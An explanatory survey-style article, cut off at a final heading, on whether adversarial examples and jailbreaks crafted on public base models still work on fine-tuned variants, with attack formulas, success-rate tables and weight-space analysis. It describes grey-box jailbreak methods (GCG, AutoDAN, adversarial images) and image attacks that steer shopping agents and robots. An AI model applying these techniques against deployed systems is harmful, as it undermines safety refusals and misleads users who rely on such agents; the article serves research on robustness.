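# Adversarial examples that survive fine-tuning

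## What does it mean for an adversarial example to survive fine-tuning?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The most direct ways to make one require the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Many companies keep their weights private, but this may protect them less than it seems, because a private model is often a fine-tuned copy of a public one, which the company downloaded and trained further on its own data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, found sprawling family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents. The analysis covers only models that people chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many closed commercial products have a public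 parent.

Suppose a company fine-tunes Qwen2-VL, a public vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, into an assistant for its customers. An attacker downloads Qwen2-VL and, using only that copy, alters an image until the model complies with harmful requests it would normally refuse (a jailbreak). The attacker then sends the same image to the company's assistant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, using copies they had fine-tuned themselves in place of the company's assistant. Their attacker could not query these fine-tuned copies while making the image.

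The public model is the base model, with weights $\theta_0$. The company's model is a fine-tuned variant with weights $\theta'$, and the difference $\Delta = \theta' - \theta_0$ is the displacement. The image survives fine-tuning if it works at $\theta_0$ and still works at $\theta'$.

### Making the example on the base model

The original input is $x$, and the change to it is $\delta$. An attack usually has a perturbation budget, a set $S$ of changes the attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the rule that has since become standard for images, that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 16/255$, which allows up to 16 steps up or down on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

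For speech, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) ties the limit to the loudness of the recording, so the signal's power must be at least 27 decibels above the perturbation's, or roughly 500 times as great. Wang and colleagues set no pixel budget for their jailbreak images. This is reasonable when the attacker uploads the picture and doesn't need to hide it from anyone, but it makes their attack hard to compare with one limited to 16/255.

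The attacker then needs a loss to minimize. The attack loss $\ell(x+\delta;\theta)$ is low when the attack succeeds on weights $\theta$. It can be the negative of the model's ordinary training loss if any wrong answer will do, or the negative log-probability of a particular output if the attacker wants that output.

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. Mądry and colleagues write the method as raising the model's loss; with the sign flipped to suit an attack loss, one step on the base model is

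$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta_t;\theta_0)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta\,\ell$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign, moves each pixel a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi_S$, which reduces any change that exceeds the budget to the budget's limit.

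Attacks often begin from a random perturbation, so a pixel with an original brightness of 120/255 might start with a perturbation of +15.2/255. With $\varepsilon = 16/255$ and $\alpha = 1.6/255$, if the pixel's gradient is −0.03, its sign is −1 and the step adds 1.6/255, which brings the perturbation to +16.8/255. This exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to +16/255, and the pixel's brightness becomes 136/255. A gradient of −3 would have produced the same change, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. The attack updates all pixels at once and repeats the process, often for about ten steps and sometimes for hundreds.

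A prompt cannot be changed in such small steps, because it consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). Attacks on language models therefore use the gradient to pick promising token swaps, but the objective has the same form.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the method from 100,000 random points around the same image, on small image-recognition benchmarks. The final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. So a model can have many different adversarial examples near one input, all about equally good, and an attacker can't tell from the base model's loss alone which of them will also work on someone else's weights.

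### Transfer, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model, the surrogate, and succeeds on another, the target. Most research on transfer concerns unrelated models, often with different architectures (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*). Basic attacks transfer poorly between such models. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a basic iterative attack had a 99.6% success rate on its surrogate, a convolutional network, but 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a different internal design. Transfer to a fine-tuned model should be easier because its training started from the surrogate's weights, but how much easier has to be measured.

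An attacker's options depend on what they know and can access. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, but may be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between. We use the term more narrowly here, for an attacker who has $\theta_0$ and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but has neither $\theta'$ nor the fine-tuning data.

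Researchers have not settled on a name for this attacker. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, a study of jailbreaks on language models, use the term "no-box" because the attacker gets no feedback from the target. Nafez and colleagues call this a zero-query black-box attack. Studies also differ in what they allow the attacker to use or do, which affects the results more than the name does. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, a study of image classifiers, give their attacker the same test images that the target will see, so each image can get its own perturbation. An attacker without those images has to build a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on many inputs, which is harder. Tan and colleagues let their attacker fine-tune additional copies of the base model on unrelated data, which gives some idea of how fine-tuning changes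 the weights.

### Which weights fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the displacement $\Delta$ can have a non-zero entry anywhere in the network. The attacker therefore cannot assume that any internal quantity of the target is unchanged.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a correction of restricted form. For a weight matrix $W_0$ the variant uses

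$$W' = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, training sets 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million. It is easy to conclude that LoRA leaves most of the matrix alone, and that is wrong. The product $BA$ generally changes every entry of the matrices it touches; the low rank limits the pattern of the change, and the matrices without a correction stay as they were. LoRA is one of several such methods. AdaptFormer, which Zheng and colleagues also test, attaches small new modules beside the frozen layers.

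The lightest option is to train only a new output layer. Suppose a company wants a classifier for 100 kinds of aircraft and has a base model trained on 1,000 everyday objects. It replaces the final layer with a new one that has 100 outputs and trains only that layer. All earlier layers keep their weights from $\theta_0$, so an attacker can compute the target's internal features exactly for any altered image. But the new layer has no counterpart in $\theta_0$, and the attacker may not know the list of classes. An attack loss based on the base model's outputs may therefore not help much, which is why many attacks on classifiers target internal features.

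A vision-language model has parts that a company can train separately: a vision tower that encodes the image, a language model that writes the answer, and a projector that connects them. Wang and colleagues fine-tune copies of a base model in four ways, training the language model alone, with the projector, with the vision tower, or with both. When they train only the language model, the attacked image produces the same encoding as in the base model, and only the language model's processing of that encoding changes. Training the vision tower changes the encoding too.

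### An average over weights nobody has shown the attacker

The attacker wants $\ell(x+\delta;\theta')$ to be low and cannot evaluate it. The natural substitute is to ask what fine-tuned variants of this base model tend to look like. If $P$ is the distribution of plausible fine-tuned weights, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim P}\big[\ell(x+\delta;\theta')\big],$$

that is, choose the perturbation within the budget whose attack loss is lowest on average over the variants that might be out there.

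In a made-up example, perturbation A has an attack loss of 0.1 on the base model and 3, 4 and 5 on three fine-tuned variants. Perturbation B has a loss of 0.6 on the base model and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the variants. Projected gradient descent at $\theta_0$ favors A, which has the lower loss on the base model. But the average loss over the variants is 4 for A and 0.8 for B, so an attacker who could compute that average would choose B despite its slightly higher loss on the base model.

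The attacker does not know $P$, and the methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it. An ordinary attack on the base model puts all the probability on $\theta_0$, which assumes that fine-tuning changes nothing. Random weight perturbation adds Gaussian noise to $\theta_0$. An ensemble uses a few trained models, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports strong transfer to most targets from attacks on eight closely related models. The older literature on transfer has a similar formula, but Gu and colleagues describe a family of attacks that average over random resizings, shifts and other transformations of the input instead of over weights, with the surrogate held fixed. Some attacks do not model $P$ and instead try to disrupt features that fine-tuning is likely to preserve.

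The formula somewhat oversimplifies the problem. Average loss is an imperfect measure of the chance of success, because one variant with an enormous loss can dominate the mean even when the attack works on all the others. An average is roughly the right goal for an attacker targeting a whole family of products. But someone who wants to break one company's assistant faces a single draw from $P$, and an excellent average doesn't help if that draw is unusual. $P$ can also change, because it depends on the data, learning rates and training lengths that companies choose.

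### How to count survivals

The measurement has two stages. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which attacks models that classify brain-wave recordings, expresses both in one formula. The attacker first builds the adversarial example using only the public encoder and some reference data, and the example is tested on the private model only afterwards. This separation is easy to break. For example, Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack they compared and reported the best result for each, which an attacker who never sees the target's answers could not do.

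The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the target does what the attacker wants. Studies differ in what they count as a success.

| Source | What counts as success | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The fine-tuned classifier gives any wrong label | All test images |
| Gu and colleagues, "fooling rate" | The example also fools the target | Only examples that fooled the surrogate |
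| Tan and colleagues, "transfer success rate" | A judge model rates the answers of both base and variant as harmful | All adversarial prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | The reply contains the attacker's chosen phrase and no refusal keyword | All harmful requests |
| Nafez and colleagues | The share of wrongly transcribed words rises far above its normal level | No fixed threshold |

Suppose an attacker makes 100 prompts. Sixty work on the base model; of those, 30 also work on the variant, and 5 others work on the variant only. The plain success rate on the target is 35%, the transfer success rate of Tan and colleagues is 30%, and the fooling rate is 50%. The fooling rate is closest to the everyday meaning of survival, but it can be high even for an attack that rarely works on the base model. A low success rate on the target is also ambiguous without the base model's rate, because fine-tuning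 may have broken the attack, or the attack may have rarely worked on the base model either.

The rate on clean inputs matters as much. Zheng and colleagues count every error as a success, including errors the model makes with no attack at all. One of the attacks they test, a universal perturbation known as PAP, scores 56.16% on a fully fine-tuned classifier of aircraft types and 19.71% on a sibling trained on CIFAR-10, a set of ten simple object classes. The aircraft classifier looks nearly three times as vulnerable. But its accuracy on untouched images is only 60.07%, so 39.93% of the "successes" would have happened anyway, against 1.38% for the CIFAR-10 model. Subtract these and the attack added about 16 points of error in the first case and 18 in the second. (Measured against the accuracy each model had to lose, it comes to 27% and 19%, so even the order depends on the choice.)

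In speech recognition, the measure is the gap between a model's error rates on clean and attacked recordings. Nafez and colleagues report that their fine-tuned targets had an average word error rate of 16.4% on clean recordings and 92.6% on attacked ones.

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which changes the clean rate for jailbreaks independently of the attack. When Wang and colleagues sent harmful requests without an adversarial image to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, it failed to refuse 0.38% of them. After its language model was fine-tuned on general-purpose data, it failed to refuse 45.38%. An ordinary adversarial image with a budget of 16/255 raised the tuned copy's non-refusal rate to 91.03%, but the reply that the attacker had optimised for appeared in only 3.53% of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these successes to the general loss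 of safety, but this seems too hasty, because that loss accounts for the first 45 points and the image apparently added about as many again, even though it had mostly stopped producing the intended reply. However, a reply that is not a refusal may not be harmful or even make sense.

So the same image barely survives by one criterion and survives fairly well by the other. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses the stricter criterion for image classifiers, and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose.

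An adversarial example that works on a fine-tuned variant might have worked on any similar model, related or not, in which case its success has little to do with inheritance. Many evaluations don't check for this. Tan and colleagues do, by attacking each variant with prompts from its own base model and with prompts from unrelated ones. The prompts from the variant's own base did significantly better.

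## How often do ordinary adversarial examples survive fine-tuning?

Survival rates vary widely. When an attacker works only on the base model and doesn't account for fine-tuning, some adversarial examples work almost as well on a fine-tuned variant as on the base model. Others lose more than half of their effect, and in a few tests almost nothing survives. The measurements come from systems as different as chat models, shopping agents, robots and fake-face detectors, so they are more useful for working out what makes an attack last than for calculating an average.

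### Does it help the attacker that the models are related?

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) gave an early answer using small networks that read digits. They trained a surrogate on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and prepared a target for USPS, a similar set, in three ways. The first target started from random weights and was trained only on USPS digits. The second was the MNIST network fine-tuned on USPS. For the third, they fine-tuned both the surrogate and the target from a network that had learned to read house numbers, which made the two siblings.

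Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. Here it could change each pixel by about 16/255. Among digits that the target had classified correctly before the attack, the altered images fooled the independent target less than 20% of the time, the sibling 29.41% of the time and the fine-tuned target 82.47% of the time.

The 82% probably overstates the danger for larger systems. The target was fine-tuned on only 74 USPS images, so it may not have moved far from the surrogate, and both networks sorted images into the same ten classes. The attack was also a crude, single-step one. On this task, images made on the surrogate did more damage to the target than images made by the same method on the target itself. Fine-tuning seems to have made the target more resistant to single-step attacks on its own gradients without removing the weaknesses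 it shared with the surrogate.

A family connection also helped transfer less when the tasks were less alike. With equal amounts of training data, transfer to an MNIST network was stronger when its parent had learned USPS digits than when its parent had learned house numbers. In one comparison, a common ancestor made transfer worse on a measure that adjusts for how well the target resists direct attacks. The ancestor had learned handwritten digits, and its two descendants then learned digits on colored backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the first task was too unlike the other two.

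Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, could separate several kinds of relatedness between detectors because they trained 60 detectors of faked faces, one for every combination of six network designs, two pretraining tasks (general image recognition or face recognition) and five sets of fakes. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images by at most 8/255 to make it classify them as authentic, then tested the altered images on the other 59. They did this once with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and once with CW-EOT, which averages its loss over small rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise.

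Most transfers failed. Of the fakes that the target had originally caught, an average of 7.21% got past it with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. With other factors held fixed, a shared pretraining task raised the success rate by 9.39 percentage points for AutoAttack and 21.25 for CW-EOT, and a shared network design raised it by 22.34 and 13.48 points, respectively.

Mamede and colleagues read the pretraining result as a sign that fine-tuning does not erase sensitivities a model acquired in pretraining. The result gives some support for this, but less than it appears to. Two detectors can start from the same weights only if they share both the pretraining task and the design, and about six in seven of the comparisons behind the pretraining figures involve different designs. The figures therefore mix the effect of inheriting the same weights with the effect of learning from the same images.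 The detectors also have at most a base model in common, and the experiment did not test whether adversarial examples made on a base model fool a detector fine-tuned from it. Each combination was trained only once, so some of the differences between detectors may be due to chance.

The contrast is sharper for language models. Tan and colleagues tested prompts optimized jointly on two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna. The prompts succeeded in 40.2% of cases on fine-tuned variants of Llama-2-7B-chat, but in only 0.6% on variants of Llama-2-13B-chat, a larger model in the same series. The larger model may account for part of the gap, since most of the attacks they tried, though not all, did worse on its variants. But prompts optimized on the larger model itself still succeeded in 9.4% of cases on those variants, so coming from the same developer and series clearly helped prompts transfer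 much less than sharing the starting weights did.

### How much of the attack is lost

To measure how much an attacker loses by not having the fine-tuned weights, one can craft the same kind of attack on both the original model and its fine-tuned variant, then test both attacks on the variant. Tan and colleagues did this with eight chat models that already refused harmful requests, fine-tuning each on five general datasets that covered instruction following, programming and school mathematics. They then attacked the variants with 100 harmful requests, using two well-known methods. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of tokens to the request and uses the gradient to choose token swaps that improve it, usually producing nonsense. AutoDAN evolves readable text by mutation and selection.

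The table gives the percentage success rate on the fine-tuned variants, averaged over each base model's five variants. A grey-box attacker could make only the prompts in the "on base" columns.

| Base model | GCG, made on base | GCG, made on variant | AutoDAN, made on base | AutoDAN, made on variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4 | 47.4 | 6.2 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4 | 29.6 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
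| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 34.8 | 19.4 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2 | 43.8 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 89.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4 | 65.0 | 28.2 | 53.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6 | 70.2 | 50.4 | 87.4 |

Averaged over the eight families, GCG prompts made on the base model succeed about 22% of the time, and those made on the variant about 50%. For AutoDAN, the averages are 37% and 60%. An attacker without access to the variant therefore achieves a bit under half the success rate of an attacker with access when using GCG, and a bit over 60% of that rate when using AutoDAN.

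Tan and colleagues calculate their transfer success rate over all GCG prompts, including any that never worked on the base model. The share of working prompts that survive fine-tuning could therefore be much higher, so their result doesn't mean that fine-tuning breaks more than half of them.

The readable prompts may last better because they work through their meaning, which fine-tuning is unlikely to change, while a nonsense string depends on quirks in how the model processes particular tokens. This is a guess, and there is reason to be cautious about it, because AutoDAN hardly worked on variants of the two Llama-2 models even with full access.

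Whether a prompt will transfer may be partly predictable. Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the base model's internal activations, and it predicted transfer to an unseen variant with about 75% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive if few of the test prompts transferred, because at the 24.4% rate for Llama-2-7B in the table, always predicting that a prompt won't transfer would be right about 76% of the time.

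Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, used variants that other groups had published, which are closer to what an attacker would face than the ones Tan and colleagues made themselves. Seip and Hein studied computer-use agents, models that look at screenshots and operate a browser for a user. Their attacker is a seller who can alter one product photo in an online shop by up to 8/255 and wants the agent to pick that product out of five.

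They tried two attacks. The first, an ordinary one, raises the probability that the model writes a thought choosing the product. The second, which they designed, draws the model's attention to the photo. Neither attack accounts for fine-tuning. For comparison, they also printed the words "Choose this product" on the photo. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent picked the attacker's product when it was instructed to reason before acting.

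| Model | Unaltered photo | Ordinary attack | Attention attack | Printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (base model) | 20.8 | 65.2 | 94.4 | 55.0 |
| PEARL (variant) | 20.9 | 60.5 | 93.3 | 57.0 |
| SEA-LION-VL (variant) | 19.7 | 61.5 | 94.0 | 49.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (variant) | 20.4 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 34.0 |

An agent choosing at random would pick the product 20% of the time, so the attack's effect is the increase above 20%. The ordinary attack added 44 points on the base model, about 40 and 42 on the first two variants, and only 17 on Cosmos-Reason2. A fourth variant, fine-tuned from a different base model, GLM-4.6V, gave results similar to the first two. When Seip and Hein optimized an image jointly on three open models and showed it to two unrelated proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano, it scored only a few points higher than the unaltered photo.

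Seip and Hein conclude that the loss depends on how much fine-tuning alters the model. This may be right, but the printed words suggest another explanation for Cosmos-Reason2. Nobody optimized those words on any model's weights, and yet they lost about 60% of their effect there, much the same share as the ordinary attack lost. Perhaps this variant is just harder to sway with a product photo, by whatever means. (When the agent had to act without reasoning first, the printed words did little on either model, so that setting can't settle it.)

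An attack on robot models lost more of its success in an experiment that tested transfer in the opposite direction, from a fine-tuned model to its pretrained version. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take camera images and an instruction, produce an intermediate plan and then move a robot arm. They optimized a patch to lie on the table in view of the camera and make the robot carry out the wrong task, such as picking up a can of cola when the user had asked for an orange. In simulation, the patch succeeded in 48.05% of trials on a version of the public robot model MolmoAct fine-tuned on a robotics dataset called RT-1, and in 18.39% on the pretrained version without that fine-tuning. Random noise succeeded in 0.97% of trials on MolmoAct in the main tests, so some of the patch's effect did transfer.

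Huang and colleagues present this as a warning to companies that fine-tune public robot models, but they tested the reverse case, in which an attacker makes a patch on the fine-tuned model and uses it against the model before fine-tuning. Such a patch can exploit features that the model learned during fine-tuning, which the earlier version lacks. A patch made on the base model can exploit only features that were already there, and some of those probably remain after fine-tuning. The 18.39% could therefore be too low for an attacker who starts from the public model, though only a test of patches made on the base model and used against the fine-tuned one would show whether it is.

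Huang and colleagues also tested two versions of another robot model, InstructVLA, and success fell from 33.10% to 9.20%. Only one version receives information about the robot's own position and state, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself. The researchers took no special steps to make their patches transfer, whereas some other attacks build patches on features that many robot models share.

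### Why the rates differ

Whether ordinary adversarial examples survive probably depends on the amount of fine-tuning. In the Simulated Ensemble Attack study, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary attack images often fail after full fine-tuning of a vision-language model. The digit experiments also suggest that the amount of fine-tuning matters.

The results on chat models give this idea little support, however. GCG prompts made on the base model succeeded 21% to 27% of the time on variants of Llama-2-7B, whether the variants were fine-tuned on programming, mathematics or general instructions. Tan and colleagues also used other fine-tuned copies to design a stronger attack that tolerates fine-tuning. Its success was largely stable across learning rates and training lengths, and at most 4 points higher on LoRA variants than on ordinary ones. But these experiments don't cover heavy retraining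 on unusual data, and an attack built to tolerate fine-tuning is a poor test of how much fine-tuning weakens an ordinary one.

The purpose of the training seems to matter more. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested GCG on 13 open chat models. They optimized each 20-token trigger to work on every request in a set of 25 harmful requests, then subtracted the harmful answers that each model gave without the trigger.

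Six of the models had gone through preference optimization for safety, in which a model learns from judgments about which of several answers is better. The others had learned only by imitating example answers. Triggers from the models that earlier work had recommended as surrogates transferred to some of the models trained only by imitation, but barely raised the rate of harmful answers on any of the six preference-optimized models. Triggers made on Llama-2-7B-chat failed on Llama-2-13B-chat, and vice versa. There was often little effect to transfer, because even triggers made directly on the 13-billion-parameter model raised its rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

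The imitators looked safe because they refused many harmful requests, but Meade and colleagues found them highly susceptible to triggers. A company that fine-tunes a model on examples of polite refusals might likewise end up with a model that passes an ordinary safety check but still fails against an adversarial prompt.

These findings seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' 24.4% success rate on variants of Llama-2-7B, but the two tests differ in several ways. Every target in Tan and colleagues' main test was fine-tuned from the surrogate, whereas Meade and colleagues did not set out to compare a base model with its own variants. Tan and colleagues also made a separate prompt for each request, which is easier than finding one string that works for 25. Their targets had been fine-tuned for purposes other than safety, which can weaken refusals even without an attack, and their success measure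 doesn't subtract the harmful answers a variant would have given anyway.

The six models' resistance may not come from preference optimization itself. Several of them had also gone through extensive testing by people trying to break them, and their developers presumably put much more work into safety than a typical company fine-tuning a model for customer service. When Tan and colleagues applied preference-based training on top of their own fine-tuned models, it lowered the success rate of their stronger attack by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 54% and 76%. Those rates are still far above the near-zero rates that Meade and colleagues measured with a weaker attack.

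Attacks that succeed about equally often on the surrogate can also differ in how far past the decision boundary they push an example. In the deepfake experiment, AutoAttack fooled the surrogate detector 99.78% of the time and CW-EOT 99.96%, but CW-EOT transferred nearly three times as often. CW-EOT is designed to make the detector wrong by a set margin, and to keep it wrong when the image is shifted or rotated a little. This plausibly explains the difference, since a small change in the weights can undo an attack that only just fools the surrogate, but the experiment doesn't show whether the margin or the robustness to shifts and rotations contributed more.

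Modality might matter for a similar reason, but knowing that an attack uses images doesn't help much in predicting whether it will survive. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly, while a text attack has perhaps 20 tokens to choose, so images leave more room to find a perturbation that succeeds by more than the minimum needed. Still, image attacks gave both the best results and some of the worst. The photos in the online shop lost almost none of their success on two variants, and the robot patches lost most of theirs. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reported only partial transfer even between near-identical models.

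Some of the spread comes from differences in what the attack has to achieve. The shopping agent makes one choice among five products, and the attacker only needs to influence that choice. The robot has to carry out the whole wrong task. In a hypothetical task with 35 steps, where the patch must mislead the model at every step, a 98% success rate per step would make the robot complete the wrong task in 49% of trials, and a 95% rate would make it do so in 17%. A loss of three points per step could therefore produce a drop like the one between the two MolmoAct versions. The robot also has to be competent enough to finish the wrong task, so a clumsier version would score lower even if the patch misled it just as well.

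Attackers also succeed more often when they can make more attempts. Mamede and colleagues' average success rates of 7.21% and 19.52% are for an attacker with one surrogate and one try per image. They calculated that success would rise to 64.48% if the attacker could pick, for every image, the best result from either attack and from any detector that had a different design from the target and had not seen all of the target's training fakes. Picking the best result requires knowing how the target responds, so this is an upper limit for an attacker with no feedback. But an attacker who can submit many versions of an image, and needs only one to get through, is closer to 64.48% than to the averages.

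## Where do fine-tuned weights lie relative to the base model?

An attack designed to survive fine-tuning relies on a guess about where the fine-tuned weights will lie. Adding Gaussian noise to the base weights $\theta_0$ assumes that fine-tuned weights are scattered around $\theta_0$ equally in every direction, but real ones are much less random.

### Similar data, similar directions

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 120 million weights, on 36 text-classification datasets. They compared the resulting models by the cosine of the angle between their displacements,

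$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)=\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the length of a displacement, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if two models moved away from the base model in the same direction and 0 if they moved at right angles to each other. Straight-line distance between the models produced no clear groups, probably because weights tend to grow during training whatever the data.

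Gueta and colleagues trained models on 12 of the datasets, using 20 random seeds for each, then clustered the models into 12 groups using only the cosines. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. Clustering a wider set of models by task (sentiment, topic, or whether one sentence follows from another) was 90% accurate. Subject matter had a weaker effect, and models trained on Twitter posts were hard to separate from the rest. The amount of data made little difference to the direction, since models trained on 200 to 3,000 examples still grouped by dataset.

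An attacker who can guess what a company trained its model to do can probably guess something about the direction the weights moved, but only with the right base model. Gueta and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from a second version of RoBERTa-base, which other researchers had pretrained, and found that the models grouped by base model regardless of the fine-tuning data. They suggest that pretraining moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does.

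### The region between fine-tuned models

If two models have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the points on the straight line between them are

$$\theta(\alpha)=\alpha\,\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and each point is itself a model that one can run. Gueta and colleagues tested such models after training a new output layer for each, which allowed them to compare models fine-tuned for different tasks. Between models fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the loss stayed as low as at the two ends or fell lower. They then sampled from the whole region that five such models enclose, and the sampled models beat the fine-tuned ones in 88% of comparisons. Going past either end of a line quickly ruined performance. The region therefore resembles a basin with a flat floor and steep walls, and fine-tuning tends to stop near its edge.

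Networks trained separately from random starting weights usually have no straight low-loss path between them. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) explains that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behavior. Two separately trained networks may therefore have learned similar features in a different order, in which case a point halfway between them mixes unrelated neurons. Researchers can often recover a low-loss path by matching up the neurons first. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly avoid the problem, presumably because fine-tuning leaves their neurons in the same order.

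Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found similar paths in a much smaller space. They froze 18 language models and trained one vector per layer to produce a behavior such as answering in French, adding the vectors to the model's activations on every input. On the straight line between two independently trained sets of vectors for the same behavior, the worst point typically kept 99% of the gain.

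Even fine-tuned models may not be connected by low-loss paths. Gueta and colleagues cite earlier work that found several separate basins for a single dataset. More importantly for an attacker, the task loss stays low along these paths, but the attack loss is a different function of the weights and may not. A classifier halfway between two others may label ordinary text as well as they do and still resist an adversarial input that fools both.

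Gueta and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with random ones. They moved RoBERTa-base's weights in random directions by the average distance that fine-tuning moves them. Across the 12 datasets, the fine-tuned models did better than the randomly moved ones in 89.8% of comparisons, even though each fine-tuned model had trained on only one of the datasets. But random movement from the center of the models fine-tuned on MNLI did not reduce performance on MNLI, out to the distance at which those fine-tuned models lie.

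The two results are consistent if training runs on the same data all move the weights in one shared direction and otherwise differ in ways that hardly matter for the task. As a made-up example, suppose each fine-tuned model lies at distance 10 from the base model, and the displacements of any two models have a cosine of 0.5. The center of many models then lies about 7.1 from the base model, and each model lies about 7.1 from the center. Noise around the base model can imitate the scatter between runs but not their shared movement.

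### How many weights change, and in what pattern

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public language models before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference optimization, rewards better answers over worse ones. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. They also measured the rank of the change to each weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the change acts.

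Rank can mislead, because a direction in which the matrix barely changed counts as much as one in which it changed a lot. Gröger and colleagues used the stable rank instead,

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2^2},$$

which divides the sum of the squared entries of the change $\Delta W$ by the squared strength of its strongest direction. A low value means that a few directions hold most of the change. The table sets their measurements beside the values for Gaussian noise added to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, where the stable rank is about a quarter of the matrix's width.

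| Change to the base model | Weights unchanged | Rank | Stable rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public models | 6–15% | – | – | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Full-matrix training on narrow behaviors | – | High | 47 (median) | Gröger and colleagues |
| LoRA with rank 8 | All outside the adapted matrices | At most 8 | At most 8 | Follows from the method |
| Reinforcement learning, public models | 68.5–96.0% | 99.2–99.8% of the maximum | – | Mukherjee and colleagues |
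| Gaussian noise | Almost none | Maximum | About 1,000 | Calculation |

Going by stable rank, trained changes are far more concentrated than noise. If the full-matrix update and the noise have the same total size, the strongest direction of the update is nearly five times as strong as that of the noise. For LoRA with rank 8 it is at least eleven times as strong. (The models that Gröger and colleagues trained vary in width, so the figure for full-matrix training is rough.)

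Reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, though the changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 training steps. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data rather than to reinforcement learning itself, since few weights change when the examples resemble what the model would already write. Supervised training on a selection of a model's own answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference optimization on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. An attacker therefore can't reliably judge how many weights changed from the training method alone.

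Which weights change is also partly predictable. When two runs differed only in their random seed, the second run also changed about 60% of the weights that the first changed, against 36.7% expected by chance. When the runs differed in seed, dataset and algorithm, the overlap was 59.1% of one run's changed weights and 33.2% of the other's, against 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance. An attacker could in principle add noise only to weights that tend to change, but two runs could still move the same weight in opposite directions.

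Part of the sparsity may come from rounding. The models' weights are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A smaller change can disappear when the weight is rounded for storage, so some weights that appear unchanged may have moved a little during training. This hardly matters to the attacker, because the target runs on the stored weights.

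### The length and direction of Gaussian noise

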